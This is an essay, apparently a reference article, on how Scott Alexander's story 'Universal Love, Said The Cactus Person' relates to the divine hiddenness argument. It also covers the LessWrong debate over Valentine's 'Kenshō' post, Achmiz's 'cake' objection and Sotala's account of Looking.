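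The beings' refusal to give proof would make more sense if proof did harm. A commenter, Murphy, imagined that they had run controlled trials on developing civilisations. Nearly all the species that received proof had wiped themselves out, while those that heard only about love and joy did well. Murphy was joking, but the scenario gives the beings a motive other than ignorance or spite. Jiro conceded that such beings wouldn't be jerks, though their position would still differ from the narrator's. However, the bat tells the narrator that he doesn't need the factors, and never says they are dangerous. A fraud could also claim to have a secret reason for refusing.

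### Why doesn't God give signs?

In the comments under *Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person*, Alexander wrote, "I identify with the protagonist." He had tried to make the beings believable and sympathetic, but he thought their analogy breaks down, and he didn't understand their position well enough to give them a watertight argument. He thought that would require an answer to the problem of evil, the question of why a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering, or to its "New Agey version". In another comment, he said his whole point in writing the story was to satisfy, at second hand, his urge to ask God why he doesn't give signs. He thought signs would "no doubt" help God achieve his goals for people. A commenter named Mary asked how he could know that.

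The Canadian philosopher J. L. Schellenberg turned a similar complaint into an argument for atheism, first in a book of 1993. Schellenberg (2008), in *What Divine Hiddenness Reveals*, gives a version of this hiddenness argument that rests on four premises:

1. If there is a perfectly loving God, then everyone who is capable of a conscious relationship with God, and hasn't shut themselves off from it, can take part in one just by trying.
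2. Nobody can take part in such a relationship without believing that God exists.
3. Some people who are capable of the relationship, and haven't shut themselves off from it, don't believe.
4. If God exists, God is perfectly loving.

If all four premises are true, there is no God. To support the first, Schellenberg appeals to love between people. A loving mother may stand back at times, or accept that her child wants nothing to do with her, but she won't make it impossible for a willing child to reach her. He thinks love seeks such a relationship partly for its own sake. The bat's lovers also love for the sake of the beloved, but Schellenberg draws nearly the opposite moral, that someone who loves in that way makes sure he can be found.

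He supports the second premise by asking how anyone could feel grateful to God, or hear God speak, without believing that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* reports the objection that hope might be enough to start with, or the belief that God's existence is likely enough to be worth acting on. The narrator is an odd example of this, because he pleads with the beings, swears at them and asks for their help without being sure that they exist.

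The third premise covers people who lost their faith against their will, and whole cultures that never had the idea of a single loving creator. Some theologians deny that anyone is in this position. John Calvin held that everybody has a basic sense of God, and others in this tradition say that unbelievers suppress or ignore it. This is the religious form of the bat's "won't". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Hiddenness Argument against God's Existence*, Douglas Henry argued that few unbelievers, if any, have investigated as thoroughly as the question deserves. Henry's claim is hard to apply to the narrator, who has memorised a hundred digits and keeps taking a drug that makes him vomit.

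Stephen Maitzen added an objection based on geography. About 95% of people in Saudi Arabia believe in God, compared with at most 5% in Thailand. It would be strange if Thais were so much more likely than Saudis to shut themselves off from God.

The fourth premise comes from the idea of God as the greatest possible person. Some believers reply that God is beyond human categories, and so neither loving nor unloving. Similarly, the narrator finds that he can't model the beings as wanting anything. But the beings talk about little except love, so this reply doesn't help them much. The argument applies only to a perfectly loving God, so the bat, whose existence the ending confirms, could still be less loving than it sounds.

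### Which reply is the bat's?

Most critics of Schellenberg attack the first premise by suggesting reasons for a loving God to stay hidden, at least for a while. One is that if God's existence were obvious, people might obey out of fear, and so couldn't freely choose to be good. This doesn't help the bat, because learning the factors of a number wouldn't frighten anyone into obeying. Even the student, who hears the message from the beings themselves, is still free to become a slimy lawyer.

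Another reason to withhold proof is that someone who came to believe before they were ready might want God less intensely, or be too arrogant to learn anything. The bat does require the narrator to change first, since it won't factor the number until he gets out. Deiseach cited Matthew 12:38–39, where some scribes and Pharisees ask Jesus for a sign. He answers that an "evil and adulterous generation" looks for one, and will get only the sign of the prophet Jonah. Christians usually take this to mean the resurrection, so Jesus does promise a sign, though not one his questioners can demand. Deiseach also compared signs to the comforts that beginners feel in prayer, and quoted a writer who calls them sugar-plums for the feeble. But the narrator is a beginner, so by that standard he should get a sign.

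The bat comes closest to a third reply, that proof would produce the wrong kind of belief. Critics such as Paul Moser suggest that God may hold back from people who want to know about him but don't want him to change them. The narrator already has plans for his factors, and the bat may expect him to add them to his collection of facts and carry on as before.

Schellenberg answers all such replies by arguing that whatever God might achieve by hiding, he could achieve after making himself known, by withdrawing for a time from people who already believe in him. Christian mystics describe this as the dark night of the soul, in which believers still have evidence of God but can't feel his presence. The narrator, by contrast, vividly senses the beings' presence but has no evidence for them. The bat could have told him the factors and then refused to answer anything else. The narrator would still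 have had to get out of the car by himself, and the bat never explains why that would have been worse.

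## How have rationalists used the story?

On LessWrong, people came to say "get out of the car" about a deadlock that the story had made familiar, in which someone reports an insight they can't put into words and everyone else asks for an explanation or proof. A long argument of this kind began in January 2018, when Valentine, who taught at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), published *Kenshō*. The title is the Zen term for a first, incomplete moment of awakening, which Valentine said he had had the previous September. CFAR runs workshops on clear thinking, and several of the people who argued with him were his friends. Other LessWrong posts were still linking to *Kenshō* in May 2026.

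### Looking up from the phone

Valentine asks readers to imagine a world where people have forgotten how to look up from their phones. They find their way with maps and the camera, and talk only by text. One person somehow looks up, sees the world directly, and excitedly texts a friend called Alex to do the same. Alex asks what to look up. When told about the phone, Alex sends a photo of it. Alex then types "looks up", and when told to look above the text, says there is only a menu there.

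Like the driver, Alex mistakes every instruction for something to do with the equipment at hand. But the driver knows that he hasn't got out of the car, whereas Alex thinks the instruction has already been followed. Valentine made Alexander's influence explicit by linking to the story from the words "you are still looking at your phone" in his post.

He gave an example of his own failure to get through. When he told people that everything is fundamentally okay, even death, some thought he meant that nothing matters, and others that enlightened people always feel good. He instead intended "it's okay" as an instruction, like "look up", but people kept treating it as a claim to think about. He called the skill they were missing "Looking" and said that ordinary words for it would almost certainly mislead, because people fit such words into the nearest idea they already have and then believe they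 have understood.

Valentine said he wanted readers to notice a gap in their theory of knowledge and didn't mind whether they sought enlightenment. If noticing what one's present concepts leave out is a skill, a person may need some of it to see why it is worth having. One commenter compared this to alcohol, which makes people worse at both driving and judging whether they are fit to drive.

But a person with nothing to teach could say the same. Another commenter was reminded of believers who tell doubters that sin has blinded them to God's glory. Sceptics would fail to understand Valentine whether his theory was right or he was confused.

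### The demand for cake

Ben Pace, one of the first to reply, wrote that many people had offered him fundamental truths but few had much to show for them. He wanted examples of things that Valentine now did better. He would be impressed if Valentine produced a series of useful insights on an unrelated subject and then credited them to his awakening.

Valentine thought this was like asking someone who understands mathematical proof to show its value to people who don't. They might take him for a sorcerer, but they still wouldn't understand proof. He still gave Pace a list of benefits. He said he could cut through confusion far more easily. He could also catch his own unconscious social and sexual scheming, and this had helped him make up with an ex he had treated badly. He had a reserve of energy that let him work well for 36 hours or more, though this was hard on his body. He found it much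 easier to support people who were suffering, and he was revising CFAR's classes in light of what he now saw.

A friend in the thread accepted that the relationship had improved but put little weight on Valentine's account of why, because people easily make up explanations afterwards.

Said Achmiz then made a comparison that the rest of the thread argued about. A baker announces a new technique and says he has baked an amazing cake with it, but when everyone asks for a taste, he says he would rather talk about the technique. Achmiz pointed out that the cake is the only reason to be interested in the technique. When others replied that Valentine's list was the cake, Achmiz said that Valentine had only told them how good the cake was, since the benefits were vague and nobody else had vouched for them. Achmiz didn't accuse him of lying, but wondered what the ex would say in private.

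Another commenter thought cake was a poor comparison, because everyone can recognise a cake. Enlightenment supposedly changes the concepts a person uses to recognise things, so someone with the old concepts might see an example and not recognise it. If Alex asks to see what looking up is like, a photo of somebody looking up is just another picture on the phone. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter said such conversations were at least as frustrating as the one about the car in "the SSC post on cactus people".

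Achmiz answered that people didn't have to recognise enlightenment itself, only something it was good for. A user called clone of saturn had compared Looking to wiggling one's ears or whistling, which people learn by stumbling on the right movement. Achmiz agreed that whistling is hard to explain, but said that someone who had never heard it would notice at once if a friend started to whistle. One commenter suggested that Looking resembles the way artists learn to see lines and patches of colour instead of objects. Achmiz liked the comparison, which raised the same problem for Valentine, because people who can't draw can still tell that a portrait looks like its sitter.

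A user called dsatan did try to give a concrete example of what Looking can do. Most people feel uneasy when a stranger stands too close, and dsatan said that Looking lets people notice this "personal bubble" directly and expand or shrink it at will, for instance when speaking in public. Achmiz thanked dsatan for being so specific, but said that these facts about body language were familiar and that nobody needed a special skill to discover them. In reply, dsatan said that Achmiz had missed the point, which was to try the exercises and pay attention to what they felt like. By the end of the exchange, dsatan felt dismissed.

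By then the thread had begun to sound like the end of the story. One commenter quoted the narrator's scream at the bat to "JUST FACTOR THE FUCKING NUMBER!" Valentine told Achmiz that he couldn't give him cake "Because YOU WON'T LET ME."

### Is cake like the factors?

Achmiz's request was more relevant than the narrator's. Prime factors have nothing to do with love, so the bat can fairly call them beside the point. But Valentine himself said that Looking had cleared up his thinking and helped him mend a friendship, so asking to see such benefits bears on his claim. Failing to find them would count against that claim more directly than the bat's silence counts against universal love.

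One commenter argued that enlightenment might be worth having for its own sake, like a joke or a piece of music, and so have no other benefits to show as evidence. That would be a reasonable defence of a more modest claim than Valentine's.

However, the benefits Valentine describes are much harder to check than a multiplication. Friendships mend for many reasons, and nobody can compare him with a version of himself who never had a kenshō. Pace's test would have been better, since readers can judge for themselves whether a set of ideas is useful. Even then, they would have to take Valentine's word for where the ideas came from.

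Some commenters blamed the teachers. One observed that the person texting Alex repeatedly says "look up" without noticing that this gives Alex nothing to use, and that "Scott's green bat does the same thing". Another thought the sage on the mountain seemed to be dense on purpose, and argued that you can tell a driver what a car is, and how getting out would change what he sees, while he is still in it. A different LessWrong reader suggested that the cactus person can't help because it is stuck in a car of its own.

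### An explanation for people still in the car

In March 2018 Kaj Sotala, who had meditated for several years, tried to explain what Valentine had said was so difficult to explain, in a post called *My attempt to explain Looking, insight meditation, and enlightenment in non-mysterious terms*. After talking to Valentine, Sotala had concluded that he too knew how to Look and had had the same sort of awakening. He agreed that no explanation could produce the experience, but he was annoyed by the suggestion that people couldn't understand it from the outside.

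Sotala's main idea is cognitive fusion, a term from acceptance and commitment therapy. People are fused with a thought when they take it for a fact about the world. Someone in a rage, for example, may see everything as the other person's fault. Therapists teach small tricks for weakening this fusion, such as putting "I'm having the thought that" in front of the thought. Sotala thinks meditation trains the same ability more deeply, by letting people notice the steps by which their minds build an experience.

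Sotala noticed such a step while meditating to the sound of a woodblock. His mind was adding a picture of whatever was making the noise, sometimes a hammer in a dwarven mine and sometimes water dripping onto his phone. Later he caught himself thinking that he could never be happy, and found a picture of a young, cheerful, outgoing girl behind that thought. His mind had concluded that he couldn't be happy because he wasn't like her. Once he had seen the picture, he could tell that his idea of a happy person was too narrow. Sotala believed that this was the kind of thing Valentine meant by Looking.

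To explain the car, Sotala described someone going on a date with a person they badly want to impress. They would make a better impression if they stopped thinking about how important the date was. But they want to stop *because* the date is important, so every attempt reinforces the thought. He wrote that "big green bats" have this kind of trap in mind when they complain about people who stay in their cars. In a later comment, he defined a car as any belief or way of thinking that a person is fused with.

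Sotala's argument is better than the bat's. It explains, without appealing to mysteries, how trying to get out of the car can keep someone in it. Sotala recommends starting from a different motive, such as curiosity, when little is at stake, and the bat could have given the narrator the same advice. The argument applies less well to the factors the narrator demands as proof. He may be too attached to proof, but it doesn't follow that getting it would make him more attached.

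Sotala also described an experience that supports the bat. He had once tried to argue himself into the Buddhist doctrine that there is no self. He ended up half believing that he died every second and that a new person took his place, which was unhealthy, but his experience in meditation had been calm and freeing. Another commenter said meditation teachers often refuse to explain things because students so easily mistake understanding an idea for having done the exercise.

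Valentine replied that he liked the post and largely agreed with it. He accepted that someone could describe Looking in LessWrong's usual terms, but he expected trouble when people applied Looking to those terms. He had planned a series of posts, but later said he gave it up because LessWrong wasn't interested.

### If the insight is wrong

Wei Dai raised a different worry in a comment on Sotala's post. When people reason explicitly, others can point out their mistakes, and they may find some themselves. But if Looking gave someone a false answer, made them sure of it, and taught them to discount reasoning on that question, they would have no way to correct the mistake. Wei Dai feared that this could happen to LessWrong as a whole, and wanted people to understand how Looking produces knowledge before they tried it.

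A defender suggested treating what people see by Looking as data and testing the predictions that follow. Wei Dai replied that people who talked about Looking seldom mentioned data or predictions, and asked what questions he should ask them instead. He was advised to meet Valentine in person and ask to be shown how everyone has bodhicitta, the Buddhist term for the mind that seeks awakening. This was a way to come to agree with Valentine, rather than the way to find out whether he was wrong that Wei Dai had wanted.

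Valentine said that one of Wei Dai's questions already assumed LessWrong's usual picture of the world, and he called this a "Get out of the car" problem. The bat similarly tells the narrator that his objection is only something written on the windshield. Either of them may be right, but anyone who treats every objection as a symptom of the objector's limited view loses one way to find their own mistakes.

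One commenter defended intuition by pointing out that experienced mathematicians sometimes trust theirs over a long proof, since a long proof leaves many chances for mistakes. But they trained those intuitions on earlier proofs that other people could check. Looking would need a comparable record of checkable results to justify the same trust.

### What other people notice

The closest thing to an outside check came from a paper by Jeffery Martin, who interviewed people reporting a lasting form of awakening that he calls "persistent non-symbolic experience". One commenter put the number of interviewees at 1,200. Martin sorted most of the reports into four stages. People at the fourth stage said they had no sense of making decisions and simply watched life happen. Reported well-being rose with each stage, even though many people at the fourth had serious memory problems and forgot appointments.

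A commenter under *Kenshō* quoted several of Martin's observations. One man had lost his father and sister within a week and was having trouble with one of his children, but said he felt deeply peaceful. Martin asked him about signs of stress over dinner while a colleague asked his girlfriend the same questions at the bar. The man reported no stress, but she said he was sleeping badly, had lost his appetite and was tenser than usual. Martin also watched participants in private yoga sessions and found they were much less aware of their bodies than they believed. Many had expected to have to explain their transformation at work and were puzzled when nobody noticed it.

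The interview at the bar is almost exactly the check Achmiz wanted to make with Valentine's ex, but it covers only one couple, and the girlfriend may have been looking for signs of grief. In the quoted passages, Martin mostly writes "many" or "quite a few" without giving counts. Martin doesn't seem to have been hostile to his subject, since another commenter found that his books describe the same stages very favorably.

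Sotala quoted Martin's finding that even the people closest to a participant generally noticed little change, except when the participant had been depressed beforehand. This was roughly what Sotala expected. In his account, enlightened people still feel anger and grief but no longer mind feeling them, and they keep their old habits. That may explain why nobody at work noticed anything. It doesn't explain the bereaved man as well, since he seems to have been wrong about his own stress. It also suggests that enlightenment has few benefits that others can see, although Valentine had claimed such benefits.

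Martin's participants often grew more certain over time that they were in touch with a deeper reality. They also tended to dismiss other people's versions of the experience, including those from different stages, as not the real thing. They couldn't all be right about that, so their certainty was a poor guide, as Wei Dai had feared.

Another commenter used a simpler test, asking anyone who made large claims for meditation to name someone who had practised it, gone on to do something good and impressive, and given it some of the credit. About ten people had failed to name anyone. Someone replied that a person who had found a way to end suffering might well become a meditation teacher, which the commenter probably wouldn't count. The investor Ray Dalio, who came up elsewhere in the thread, is at least a partial answer, since he says that Transcendental Meditation helped him cope with being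 wrong.

### The argument resumes

In July 2023, Claybrough asked in *Jonathan Claybrough's Shortform* whether meditation makes people worse at talking to those who haven't had the same insights. He had been rereading the cake argument and was worried about his own practice. Valentine replied that he had written his post only four months after the experience, before he had learned how to teach it. He also now found the word "Looking" pompous.

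Achmiz joined in, and Valentine asked him what would count as cake for falling in love. Achmiz said that people in many cultures and periods describe the feeling in similar ways, and that observers report matching changes in behaviour, so the phenomenon is clearly real. As evidence of its value, he said that his friends in lasting relationships seemed happier, which anyone who spent time with them could see. Valentine thought he could say much the same for kenshō. He said the people he knew who had been through it were more alive and less willing to put up with lies. He added that many had also suffered breakups, financial collapse or illness along the way, and that he might be hearing mainly from those who came out well.

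Achmiz replied that his answer was only a sketch, and that he had never urged anyone to fall in love. It is reasonable to try ice cream on a stranger's word because the risk is so small, but falling in love can be a great risk, and he thought kenshō could be a greater one. He had also asked Valentine to give the same kind of answer for a paranoid delusion. Valentine couldn't see the relevance and suspected him of trying to score points. It was a fair question, though, because a deluded person may also feel that they have seen something everyone else is missing. A good case for kenshō should include something that a case for the delusion would lack.

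Later in the discussion, someone asked Valentine for an example of what he says to people. He described coaching clients who "add extra" to plain statements. A client might say "This is a cup" in a tone that means they keep it nearby because they take good care of themselves. Valentine hears this as a sign of pain they haven't recognised, and he helps them notice it. A commenter who already knew the pattern wrote "This is cake!", but would have paid more attention to the belief behind the feeling than to the feeling itself.
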